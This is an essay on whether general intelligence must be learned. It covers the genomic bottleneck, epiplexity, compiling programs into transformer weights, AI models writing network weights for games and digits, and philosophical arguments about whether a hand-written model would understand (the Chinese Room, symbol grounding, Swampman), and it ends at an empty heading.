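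An adult human brain has roughly 10^14 connections, or synapses. Storing one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, about 16,000 times the size of the human genome. Recording which of the brain's 86 billion or so neurons each synapse leads to would take about 37 bits per synapse, or some 460 terabytes in total. But a list of synapses would easily fit in the genome of a very simple animal like the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses.

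Despite this mismatch, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that most animal behavior is innate. He proposed that the brain's wiring has to pass through a "genomic bottleneck", which compresses it into a much smaller set of instructions. Animals start life with highly structured brains, which is why they can then learn so quickly, usually from far fewer examples than artificial networks need.

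There is good evidence that some complex behavior is innate. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the examples of newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to a looming shape. Hutter points out that learning alone would be risky for a robot, because its battery could run out before it had learned to recharge, and it could not try again. Animals deal with this problem through reflexes, other innate behavior and parental care, to degrees that vary by species.

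*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the compressed instructions as compact rules for growth, which activity and experience then refine. They can't specify every connection as a wiring diagram would. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed layer of a generative network, which produces new images from a short code. Genes together make some processes of development more likely than others, rather than each corresponding to a particular feature of the body.

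Researchers have tested the idea by having a small network generate the weights of a larger one. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a deterministic version, in which the small "genomic" network computes each weight, imitating how molecules on the surface of neurons guide their connections. In a stochastic version, the small network produces a range of likely values for each weight, and the program picks one at random.

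The saving can be large. Connecting every neuron in one layer of 1,000 to every neuron in another takes a million weights. Ten bits are enough to give each neuron in a layer a unique label. A small network that reads two labels and outputs the weight between those two neurons could have 20 inputs and 50 units in the middle, and would need only about 1,100 weights of its own. It couldn't produce every possible pattern of a million weights, but it could produce many regular ones.

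*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024) treats evolution as an outer loop and learning as a loop nested inside it. Evolution adjusts the genome that produces an animal's initial wiring, and the animal then learns during its life. The experiments suggest that a small genome favors simple circuits that can be reused and can adapt when the environment changes.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for networks with feedback connections. Networks with generated weights did as well as directly trained ones, and their wiring was far more compressible. The tasks were simple, such as deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The experiments show that compressed wiring can work, but not how much of human reasoning is innate.

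The size of the genome can't settle that dispute either. At 775 megabytes, the genome is too small to list all the brain's connections, but it could hold about three copies of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, by Turing's estimate of the encyclopedia's size, so it has plenty of room for innate knowledge. And if evolution is an outer loop of learning, innate knowledge is also learned in a sense, because a turtle inherits the results of a search that went on for millions of generations.

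Hutter saw a serious possible objection to short programs in the idea that evolution may have put information into our genes that guides human reasoning and that no one could derive quickly from a simple formula. If so, a designer would have to copy that information or repeat much of evolution's search. The success of language models suggests that copying the genes is unnecessary, but those models learn from text written by people with evolved brains, so they may get some of the same information indirectly.

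### Learning chess from the rules

AlphaZero is a cleaner case, because it learned without human games. Its network starts with random weights. For any position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. As the program plays against itself, a search uses these outputs to explore promising lines and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. After each game, training adjusts the weights so that the network gives higher probabilities to the moves the search preferred and estimates the result more accurately. The improved network then makes the next search better.

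Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) write in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and a short program can train a network to play, but the finished network has tens of millions of weights. At first it is hard to see where the information in those weights came from.

Almost none of the information in AlphaZero's weights is new by Kolmogorov's measure, which is the length of the shortest program that prints them. In principle, anyone with the rules, the training code and the starting number for the random-number generator could repeat the training and get exactly the same weights, so the shortest program is no longer than those ingredients combined. In complexity, the weights are much closer to a string of zeros than to an equally long record of coin tosses, even though they look random. A language model's weights are probably more complex, because a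 program to reproduce them would also need whatever information they retain from the training text.

An even shorter program, with no network, could play perfect chess by searching every line to the end of the game and working backward. But chess has more than 10^44 legal positions. At 500 million positions a second, about Stockfish 18's top speed, visiting each one once would take more than 10^35 seconds. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. AlphaZero's weights are useful because they make most of that search unnecessary.

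### Information for an observer with limited time

Finzi and colleagues argue that the usual measures of information miss this because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They propose a measure called epiplexity for the structure that a limited observer can learn from data. To define it, consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Choose the one that minimizes:

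length of P + average of log2(1 / P(X))

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity. The other term, the number of bits needed to record the data with that program's help, measures what still looks random. A string of zeros scores low on both. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program can do better than treating them as random.

If a predictor has unlimited time, the best program for predicting AlphaZero's games could be a short one that reruns AlphaZero, but with a realistic time limit, the predictor may need a longer program that contains knowledge about chess. Running a simple process can therefore create information for an observer with limited time, even though it creates almost none for one with unlimited time.

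They tested this with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbors. There are only 256 such rules. They ran three of them for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once and made no progress on rule 30, whose output was effectively random to them. They improved slowly on rule 54 with more compute, because its patterns were complicated but partly learnable. The three programs that generated the data were almost the same length and did the same amount of calculation, but only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn.

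Another experiment with rule 54 shows the trade-off between program length and running time. Some models had to predict the result of 64 steps in one go, while others could write out intermediate rows. With little compute, the direct models did better, apparently by learning many shortcuts about how patterns move and collide. Above a certain amount of compute, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and their estimated epiplexity fell sharply. They had probably found the short solution of applying the rule again and again.

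Epiplexity also varies between kinds of data. The estimates were higher for text than for chess games, and higher for both than for small images, where over 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. The higher epiplexity of text plausibly explains why training on it gives models such broad abilities. But epiplexity measures only the amount of structure in data, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. The estimates also depend on how well the researchers trained their networks, and the proof that high-epiplexity data exists guarantees only a very modest amount of epiplexity. The general argument doesn't depend on these estimates, since AlphaZero clearly gained something useful from its calculations.

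### What has to come from outside

Some knowledge can only come from observation or from someone else's record. No amount of self-play would reveal that Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, because the rules of chess are equally consistent with Kasparov winning. Self-play can't reveal the layout of a city or the meaning of an English word either. A system meant to deal with our world needs a great deal of this information, and a short program can't contain it.

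Other knowledge follows from what the system already has, as good chess strategy follows from the rules and theorems follow from axioms. A system can work these out through search or self-play if it can check the results. Such checks are possible in chess, formal proofs and much computer code, but not in most of everyday life. A system could practice in a simulation of everyday life, but people would first have to write the simulation or train it on data.

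It may not be clear which information counts as part of the starting program, because the boundary between programming and training is blurred. Hutter notes that a designer could leave all special knowledge out of AIXI's code and then present it as the first observation. A library supplied that way is formally data, but he says it would be cheating to claim that nobody had built it in.

So general intelligence must be learned in the sense that a practical system needs far more information than its designers could put in a short program. But that information doesn't all have to come from outside examples, since AlphaZero had none. The necessary calculation doesn't have to be gradient descent either. Evolution produced innate behavior by selection, and an exhaustive search could in principle find perfect chess moves without adjusting any weights.

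## Could a trained network be written directly, without training?

A trained network is a file of numbers, and it would work just as well if someone had typed them in. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts chose by hand every connection in small networks that computed logical functions. Since then people, and recently AI models, have written networks that add, sort, play arcade games and run computer programs. For every written network that works well, whoever wrote it already knew an exact method for the task.

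### Compiling a program into weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word or character of its input. It alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the input, and feed-forward layers, which work on each position separately. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language designed around these two operations. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler for RASP. An ordinary compiler turns a program into machine code, but Tracr turns it into the weights of a transformer.

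One of their examples calculates, at each position in a string, what fraction of the characters so far are "x". The program has three steps:

1. Mark every "x" with a 1 and every other character with a 0.
2. For each position, select that position and all the earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

For the string "xacx", the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the averages are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

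Tracr gives each variable its own place in the list of numbers that the transformer keeps for each position. In this model each list has 14 numbers, of which 12 describe the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. Step 1 becomes a feed-forward layer that works as a lookup table. Steps 2 and 3 become an attention layer whose weights give the same score to the current position and every earlier one, so the layer produces a plain average. Sorting a list of different numbers is not much harder. For each number, one part of the network counts how many others are smaller, which gives the number's place in the sorted list, and another part moves it there.

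Reserving a place for every variable wastes space. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the "x" counter from 14 numbers per position to 6 with almost no loss. The compressed sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but training had changed how it represented each number's target position.

The compiler Tracr was built to test tools for interpreting networks, since it produces networks whose workings are already known. The Tracr paper says it will probably never compile a full language model. A later compiler, ALTA, can also handle loops, which allows a network to add numbers of any length. But both compilers need a person to write the program.

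### Hand-written and trained networks for addition

People know exactly how to add, so addition allows a direct comparison between hand-written and trained networks. Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest to build the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 test pairs. The contest began when he asked two coding agents to train such a transformer. Claude Code's had 6,080 weights and Codex's had 1,644. By April 2026, the smallest trained entry had 62 weights and the smallest hand-written entry had 10, both with 100% accuracy.

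The counts slightly understate the networks' size. A weight that appears in several places counts once, and a fixed scheme for encoding positions doesn't count at all, so part of the solution can be in the network's layout. But the same rules apply to hand-written and trained networks, and the hand-written one is still six times smaller. Papailiopoulos's explanation is that a hand-written network doesn't have to be one that gradient descent can find.

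Language models can also write a network's weights directly. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write transformers for 13 tasks with exact solutions, such as multiplication and sorting. Claude could test and revise the networks but not train them. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on new examples, and the smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 weights.

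To find the greatest common divisor, the agent used a version of Euclid's method. The network repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. Starting from 48 and 36, it gets 12 and 36, then 24 and 12, then 12 and 12, then 0 and 12, so the answer is 12. The method takes three units, which the network applies 1,000 times.

### A computer inside a transformer

A programmer can also write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, into the weights. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how the company Percepta did this for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that languages like C can be compiled to. The transformer takes a program as input and writes out each step of running it. It has seven layers, 36 numbers per position, and about 64,000 weights, not counting the tables that convert symbols to numbers and back.

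A computer needs memory, but a transformer can't change what it has already written. Percepta's solution is to have attention look back to the step where the program stored a value. Suppose the value is at memory address j. The network labels it with the pair (2j, −j²), and to read address i it multiplies each label by (i, 1) and adds:

score = 2ij − j²

The attention score is highest when the stored address j equals the requested address i. To read address 3, for example, the scores for addresses 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8, so attention picks address 3. Percepta's transformer ran a conventional Sudoku solver this way and solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

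In principle, this network can run any program, given enough time and memory. So can a laptop, but nobody thinks a laptop is generally intelligent without the right program. Writing a universal computer into weights is quite easy, but the hard part of the problem is still finding that program.

Other researchers have compiled exact digital circuits into existing language models. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) acknowledges that calling an ordinary Python interpreter is more straightforward when the model can do so. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) compiles one language model into another, but the model it compiles had already been trained.

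### Language models that write weights for other tasks

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could write a network of 20,486 weights that plays a small version of the arcade game Breakout. It wrote all the weights in a single reply and couldn't run any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in London (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts, compared with 517 in the original experiment.

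Goworek and colleagues invented mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, and the networks Astra wrote for them averaged 515, so it had not simply memorized a Breakout network. The MIT comparison with training is much weaker evidence. A network with the same layout scored only 25 after training, but other researchers, perhaps using a different setup, have trained networks to score around 679 on Breakout.

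The original network is in effect a short program, with only 815 nonzero weights. Two of its units track the ball's direction, four more compute the column where the ball will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. The network doesn't use any information about the bricks. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were each given the weights of one of Astra's Breakout networks, along with the game's rules and code, and each translated the network back into Python without running it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested.

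Goworek and colleagues then asked for a network to recognize handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a neat set of rules. Astra had to write it without seeing any of the images. It designed detectors for features such as strokes and loops, then matched them against several imagined versions of each digit. The results were:

| How the network or method was made | Digits recognized |
|---|---|
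| Weights written by Astra | 50% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82% |
| Same network layout, trained on 60,000 images | 97% |

Random guessing would get 10%, so Astra turned a vague idea of what digits look like into something useful. But a few lines of code that average real images did far better.

School science questions show a similar gap. In Ok and Lee (2026), *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, three language models each saw ten multiple-choice questions and had to write a model to answer others. When they were free to choose a design, all three wrote a table of facts with a fixed lookup procedure. For a question about which adaptation helps a bird fly, the procedure picks "hollow bones" because the table contains the fact that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly.

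The best of these tables answered 54.4% of the questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. Small networks trained from scratch on 3,358 questions reached at most 32.7%, so writing a network can work better than training one when examples are scarce. But a model with about 750 million weights, trained on general text and then on those same questions, reached 82.1%. On MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, the written models did no better than chance. They are a bit like tiny versions of Cyc, in that they contain only what their author thought to state.

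The transformers Claude Opus 5.5 wrote to hold the facts averaged 36.1%, below the 44.1% from a plain keyword search through the same sentences. Ok and Lee suspect that the facts interfere with each other. A table keeps each fact in its own row, but a transformer stores many facts in the same numbers, so recalling one also brings up bits of others. Gradient descent deals with this interference by adjusting all the weights together, and nobody has found a way to do that nearly as well by hand.

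Mehta and colleagues also found language harder than arithmetic. To judge whether a film review was positive, their agent wrote 1,515 word patterns and a rule that a word like "not" reverses praise that follows it, which worked reasonably well. But on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, its networks did worse than always giving the most common answer.

Editing a trained network can produce more dramatic results. The MIT team had Astra change 131,072 weights in a small Chinese language model, about 0.016% of the total, and the model's score on a math test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model had been getting stuck repeating itself, and the edit mostly stopped that. A similar attempt on a model that rarely got stuck raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report on the work. So the first edit probably let the model use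 an ability it had already gained in training. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks of reading, repairing and writing weights. The best ones could write small control networks but could not yet repair a language model.

### Networks that generate weights

A network can also output another network's weights. David Ha and colleagues named these generators hypernetworks in 2016, and the small "genomic" networks that imitate DNA work the same way. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers both hypernetworks and newer methods borrowed from image generation. One of these is diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step. A diffusion model trained on weight files instead of pictures produces new sets of weights.

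Many generators produce only an adapter, a small set of numbers that adjusts a large network while its original weights stay fixed. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, for example, has a million weights. A common type of adapter represents a change to all of them as the product of two matrices, one 1,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 1,000, so the generator produces 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

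*Program-as-Weights* (2026) turns a description in English into a working tool. A language model rewrites the description and adds a few examples, and a second network converts the result into an adapter. A small fixed model then runs with the adapter attached. The adapter is new, but the fixed model supplies most of the ability.

In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models* (2024), Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues started with more than 60,000 versions of one image generator, each adjusted to draw a different person. They found the main ways in which the weights of these versions differ. Choosing a new combination of those differences gives a new working model without further training, but each new model is still the same image generator, adjusted to draw another person.

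Generators that produce whole networks work on a smaller scale. In *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues trained one that takes a prime number and outputs a network that adds numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by that prime. *NeuroGen* (2025) trains a language model on saved networks so that it can generate weights from a description of the task. Generated weights may be only a good starting point, since Asefaw reports in *WeightCLIP* that the largest gains came after a short period of ordinary training.

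*Position*, a 2026 paper by Zhangyang Wang and colleagues, argues that generated weights often match fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task) at a tiny fraction of the cost. This helps someone who needs thousands of similar models, but the comparison leaves out the cost of training the generator and the networks it learned from. A summary of the paper, The Brief's *Neural network weights as a generative resource to build new models* (2026), says that generating the full weights of a leading model is still out of reach. A generator needs many examples to learn from, and there are only a few dozen leading models, each made at enormous expense.

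### Replacing a network with a program

An author who knows the method often doesn't need a network. Goworek and colleagues asked language models to write ordinary Python programs to play the same games. Claude Opus 5's Breakout program scored 580, while the network it wrote scored about 31. Even Astra's networks scored only half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Models could also write good game programs roughly one generation before they could write good game networks, which suggests that writing weights is mostly programming in a form that is harder to work with.

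For harder tasks, an AI can search for a program by writing one, getting a score from an evaluator and revising it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve finds new algorithms this way. Mehta and colleagues used such a search to replace the trained networks that neuroscientists use to predict how the brain responds to pictures. After 600 rounds, they had 865 lines of code that measure features such as edges, color contrast and the curvature of outlines.

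On brain scans from a different study, the code's predictions for early visual areas had a correlation of 0.443 with the real responses, compared with 0.400 for the best older method that people can understand. In later areas, which respond to things like faces and places, the correlations were 0.317 and 0.256, respectively. The code doesn't replace learning completely, because a standard statistical procedure still learns how to combine its 9,996 measurements.

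Researchers can also start with a trained network and try to extract the program it has learned. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* does this for a one-layer network. The network handles the digits separately and in parallel, using different methods for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes another approach, in which researchers train a transformer restricted so that software can convert it into Python.

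Extraction gets much harder when nobody designed the network to be readable. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole and gave Astra only the weights. Astra found all nine holes and named the game, but didn't work out which action hits a mole. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 did worse with image networks, mistaking ones trained on pictures of fast food for ones trained on a standard set of animals and vehicles.

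### What the author would need to know

The number of weights is not the main obstacle. A language model writing 400 bytes a second would need about 124 years to write out the weights of Kimi K3, but 10,000 copies working in parallel would need less than five days.

Nobody knows what weights to write for a general model. Someone writing a network by hand to play Breakout can start from the goal, which is to have the paddle under the ball when it lands, and work back to a unit that predicts which column the ball will land in, and then to that unit's weights. But the best description anyone has of what a general model should do is a huge collection of text and solved problems, and training is the only known way to turn that into weights.

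An author could instead write down everything the model should know, as Lenat tried to do, but would then face the problems that stalled Cyc. Even with a complete list of facts, the author would still have to fit them into the same weights without the facts interfering with one another.

### Could a much more capable AI do it?

A network as capable as a trained one might be written directly, and no known theorem rules it out. Legg's theorem implies that a very general predictor must be complex, but an AI that has already learned a great deal could supply that complexity from its own weights. Whoever writes the network might not have to choose every weight separately, because trained networks seem to have a lot of regular structure. Tzamos expects developers to write parts of a model directly and train the rest.

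Recent progress has been fast, which is another reason to take the idea seriously. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, mostly couldn't write good programs for these games, let alone good networks. By July 2026 the leading models wrote strong programs but weak networks, and in September Astra wrote strong networks. As far as Goworek and colleagues can tell, nobody set out to train this skill. They suspect it came from training on long coding tasks.

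But all of that progress has been on tasks that a short program can do, and it isn't clear that getting better at those leads to writing a general model. Working out how trillions of weights will interact could take as much calculation as training does. If the AI tested its network on examples and kept adjusting the weights, it would be training the network by another method. The successor's knowledge would also still be learned, as it is when a language model writes out rules as code.

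The idea of writing a network without training would be much more credible if an AI wrote a digit recognizer that matched a trained one, without access to any images. A much stronger result would be a written language model that predicts new text about as well as a trained model of the same size and can do things its author never listed. Ok and Lee suggest three checks for any such claim: whether a plain search through the author's notes does just as well, how many of the weights the author really wrote, and whether the model still works on other tests. A full record of the author's calculations would also be important, to check that none of them amounted to training. Even the digit recognizer is still a long way off, with the written version scoring 50% and the trained one 97%.

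## Would a mind that was written rather than taught understand anything?

Suppose two computers run language models with exactly the same weights. One model got its weights from training on a huge collection of text, and someone typed in the other's by hand. Given the same text, both models assign the same probabilities to the next word, so no one could tell them apart by talking to them. If the trained model understands what it writes, does the typed one understand it too?

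Philosophers have given two different reasons to doubt that a written mind would understand anything. Some argue that no program is enough for understanding, however it came about, which would apply equally to both models. Others argue that understanding requires a history of learning or of contact with the world, which might rule out only the typed one. Understanding is part of sapience, so this question is separate from whether either model has feelings.

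### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program by Roger Schank at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burned hamburger and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story never says so.

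Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to match incoming symbols, by shape alone, with symbols to hand out. He doesn't know that the incoming symbols are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't know what the stories are about.

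The argument goes:

1. If running a certain program were enough for understanding Chinese, anyone who ran it would understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program by following its rules by hand.
3. He would still not understand any Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

The argument applies to any program, so Searle concluded that no program is enough for understanding. In his terms, a program has syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form, but no semantics, or meaning. He accepted that machines can think and counted brains among them. He allowed that something made of different materials might think too, if it had the same causal powers as a brain.

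Searle's argument applies to learned programs as well as hand-written ones. Schank's program was hand-written, but Searle wrote that his conclusion held "regardless of how it was programmed". Training is also a program, so he could carry it out in the room too, starting with random weights and a pile of Chinese text and working out every adjustment with a pencil. The resulting network would write good Chinese, but he still wouldn't understand the language.

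### Could something else in the room understand?

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and his notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be in him, so if he doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system.

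That doesn't quite follow. A laptop can simulate an old game console that may be unable to open files the laptop can open. So a system that someone carries out in their head might also understand different things than that person does. Searle replied that any Chinese "subsystem" would know only that one squiggle follows another, while the English speaker knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, and the dispute is about whether anything else in the system knows more. Searle was right, though, that good answers alone don't prove that a second mind exists.

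The argument also relies on an intuition about a man shuffling symbols, which may be unreliable for a process as large as a language model. GPT-2 uses nearly all of its 1.6 billion weights for each word or piece of a word. The man would need about 50 years for each one if he did one multiplication a second without sleeping.

Another objection, the robot reply, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving arms, so that its symbols have some connection to things. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply already concedes that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot. The camera's output reaches him as more Chinese symbols, and some of the symbols he sends out move the arms, but he doesn't know either of these things and understands no more than before.

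The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man doing this with water pipes, opening and closing valves according to a rule book, with one connection for each synapse. The right answers come out, but Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He argued that they copy the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

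But some simulations do produce the real thing. A computer simulating a pocket calculator gives you the actual sum, although Searle would add that it has no idea that "4" means four. So a lot depends on whether understanding is more like rain, which a computer can only simulate, or more like arithmetic, which it can actually do. Searle thought understanding was a biological product, like milk, but he didn't identify the causal powers that produce it. The Chinese Room is a good argument that producing the right answers doesn't guarantee understanding, but a much weaker one that no program could produce understanding.

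### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The robot reply raises the question of how a symbol could come to mean something to the system that uses it. Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words you don't know, so you never find out what any of them means. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something similar, but they already speak a language and know a lot about the world. Harnad thought that no one could learn a first language this way, even with access to everything ever written in Chinese.

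His solution was to connect some basic words to things through the senses. A neural network could learn which image features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and could learn to detect stripes in the same way. The system could then define "zebra" as a horse with stripes. The new word would get its meaning from "horse" and "stripes", and the system could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one.

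This account requires a connection to the world, but not necessarily a history of learning. Harnad allowed that some feature detectors may be innate, although he thought people must learn most of them because evolution couldn't anticipate every category. His test of grounding is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. If the trained and typed models both had cameras, they would pick out horses equally well because their weights are identical, so both would pass the test or both would fail.

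A language model trained only on text has exactly the resources Harnad considered insufficient. He expected programs without grounding to keep making absurd mistakes, such as not knowing that a phone still exists after you hang up and leave the room. Language models now easily answer questions about such things, so text evidently conveys more about the world than he expected. But Harnad could still object that the model's words mean something only to the people reading them. He regarded grounding as a problem for explaining minds, not necessarily for building useful machines.

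### A person with no past

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a stranger case. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This "Swampman" greets Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody notices any difference.

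Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognize his friends because he has never met them. He also argued that Swampman doesn't mean anything by the word "house", because he never learned it in a context that would give it a meaning. Davidson didn't see how Swampman could have any thoughts.

Davidson reasoned that the meaning of our words depends partly on what caused us to use them. If only seeing the moon causes someone to say a certain sentence, the sentence probably means that the moon is there. He compared this to sunburn. Two people's skin can be in exactly the same condition, but if the sun burned one and a lamp burned the other, only the first has a sunburn.

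Nobody can remember a wedding they never attended, so Swampman has at best an illusion of remembering it. But "remember" and "recognize" refer to the past by definition, so this doesn't show that Swampman can't add 17 and 25 or notice that a bridge looks unsafe. Davidson's broader claim needs a theory of why all meaning should depend on history.

Davidson didn't rule out artificial minds, or even accidental ones. He thought Swampman just needed time to build up the right connections with the world.

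### Meaning as a job to do

Some philosophers base such theories on biological function, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. They start from the fact that thoughts can be mistaken. Suppose you see crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If a brain state represented whatever caused it, this one would mean "cat or crumpled paper", and you couldn't be wrong.

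Fred Dretske's solution was that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Through learning, a brain state that indicates cats comes to control behavior because it indicates them. If crumpled paper later triggers that state, this is a mistake because the state isn't performing its function. Ruth Millikan instead looked at the systems that use a signal and the conditions that allowed them to perform their functions in the past. A signal in a frog's brain makes it snap at small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's approach, the signal means something like food, because snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there was food to catch.

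Neither kind of job is always easy to identify. Dretske discussed bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to swim down toward water with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet can lead them upward to their death. The bacteria have made a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is only to indicate the local direction of magnetic north.

Brendan Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998) illustrates what these theories imply for Swampman. Suppose an exact duplicate of a man appears just as the man has a heart attack. The man's heart is malfunctioning, because evolution selected hearts for pumping blood. Nothing selected the duplicate's heart for anything, so it isn't malfunctioning, even if the duplicate is about to die. Likewise, if the duplicate's brain states have no function, they can't misrepresent anything, so they can't represent anything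 correctly either.

Lalor agrees that meaning requires a causal history, but he thinks a very short one could be enough. Suppose Swampman appears in front of a fly, follows it with his eyes and tries to shoo it away. Lalor argues that by then, the states controlling his behavior are about the fly. Millikan and Karen Neander held the stricter view that without an evolutionary past, Swampman couldn't even learn, but could only behave as if he were learning.

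### Three ways to type in a network

Under these theories, whether the typed model understands anything depends on how the person who typed it knew which numbers to enter. If they copied the trained model's weights, the numbers are there because training favored them, so the copy should inherit whatever functions the original has, much as a child's heart inherits the function of its parents' hearts. A theory that denied this would have trouble accounting for ordinary AI products, because companies train a model once and then run copies of the file.

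The author could also have worked out the weights from what they know about the world. The weights would then have a history of design, and their functions would come from the author's intentions, as a trackpad's functions come from its designer's. This is a problem for theories that try to explain how meaning first arises, because the author's thoughts already have meaning. The model might at first have only meaning borrowed from the author, although on a view like Lalor's it could soon acquire its own through use.

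Finally, the author could have typed the right weights at random. This is the true equivalent of Swampman and the only version in which the weights have no relevant history, which makes it the clearest case of a written model without meaning. But it will never happen. Even for Karpathy's tiny name-making network, with 4,192 weights of two bytes each, the chance of hitting exactly the right numbers is less than one in 10^20,000.

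The trained model doesn't automatically pass either. Training first rewards a language model for predicting words, so its internal states might have the function of tracking the word "milk" rather than milk itself. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argued in 2023 that further training on people's preferences can give a model's states functions that involve the world, for example when that training rewards factual accuracy. They thought word prediction alone might sometimes do this too, in limited areas.

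In the same year, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a model's words may refer to things because the text it receives already has a history connecting it to the world. Similarly, you can talk about Aristotle without having met him because your use of his name goes back through other people to him. If this is right, Harnad's dictionary is less isolated than it looks, because its words already refer to things. The typed model also receives words with a history whenever a person asks it a question, but it is unclear whether that would be enough for its own words to refer to things without any training text.

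### What identical weights leave open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains functionalism as the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles, meaning what causes them and what they cause, rather than by what they are made of. The trained and typed models have the same internal states in the same present causal roles, so functionalists who define roles by present causes and effects would conclude that both models understand or neither does.

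The strongest argument for their side is that the two models have all the same abilities. If the trained model can follow a proof, find the error and explain it, the typed one can too, through the same internal steps. Once the weights and inputs are the same, a difference in origin can't affect any later output. To return to Davidson's comparison, you can't tell from knowing that the sun caused a burn whether it hurts more than an identical burn from a lamp.

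Defenders of the history-based theories can accept all of this. Several see their theories as discoveries about what beliefs are, like the discovery of what water is made of, so they aren't troubled that the result for Swampman seems odd. They can also point out that a structure's history explains why it is there. The remaining disagreement is about whether the typed model's word "milk" refers to milk, and whether its false statements count as mistakes.

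The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can hold a history-based theory of reference and still accept a "narrow" kind of content that depends only on what is inside the system. Under this compromise, the two models would have the same narrow content even if their words differed in what they referred to. This seems the most sensible position because it explains why history matters to memory and reference without making history necessary for reasoning. A difference in reference alone also wouldn't make the typed model less generally intelligent.

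### Block's lookup table

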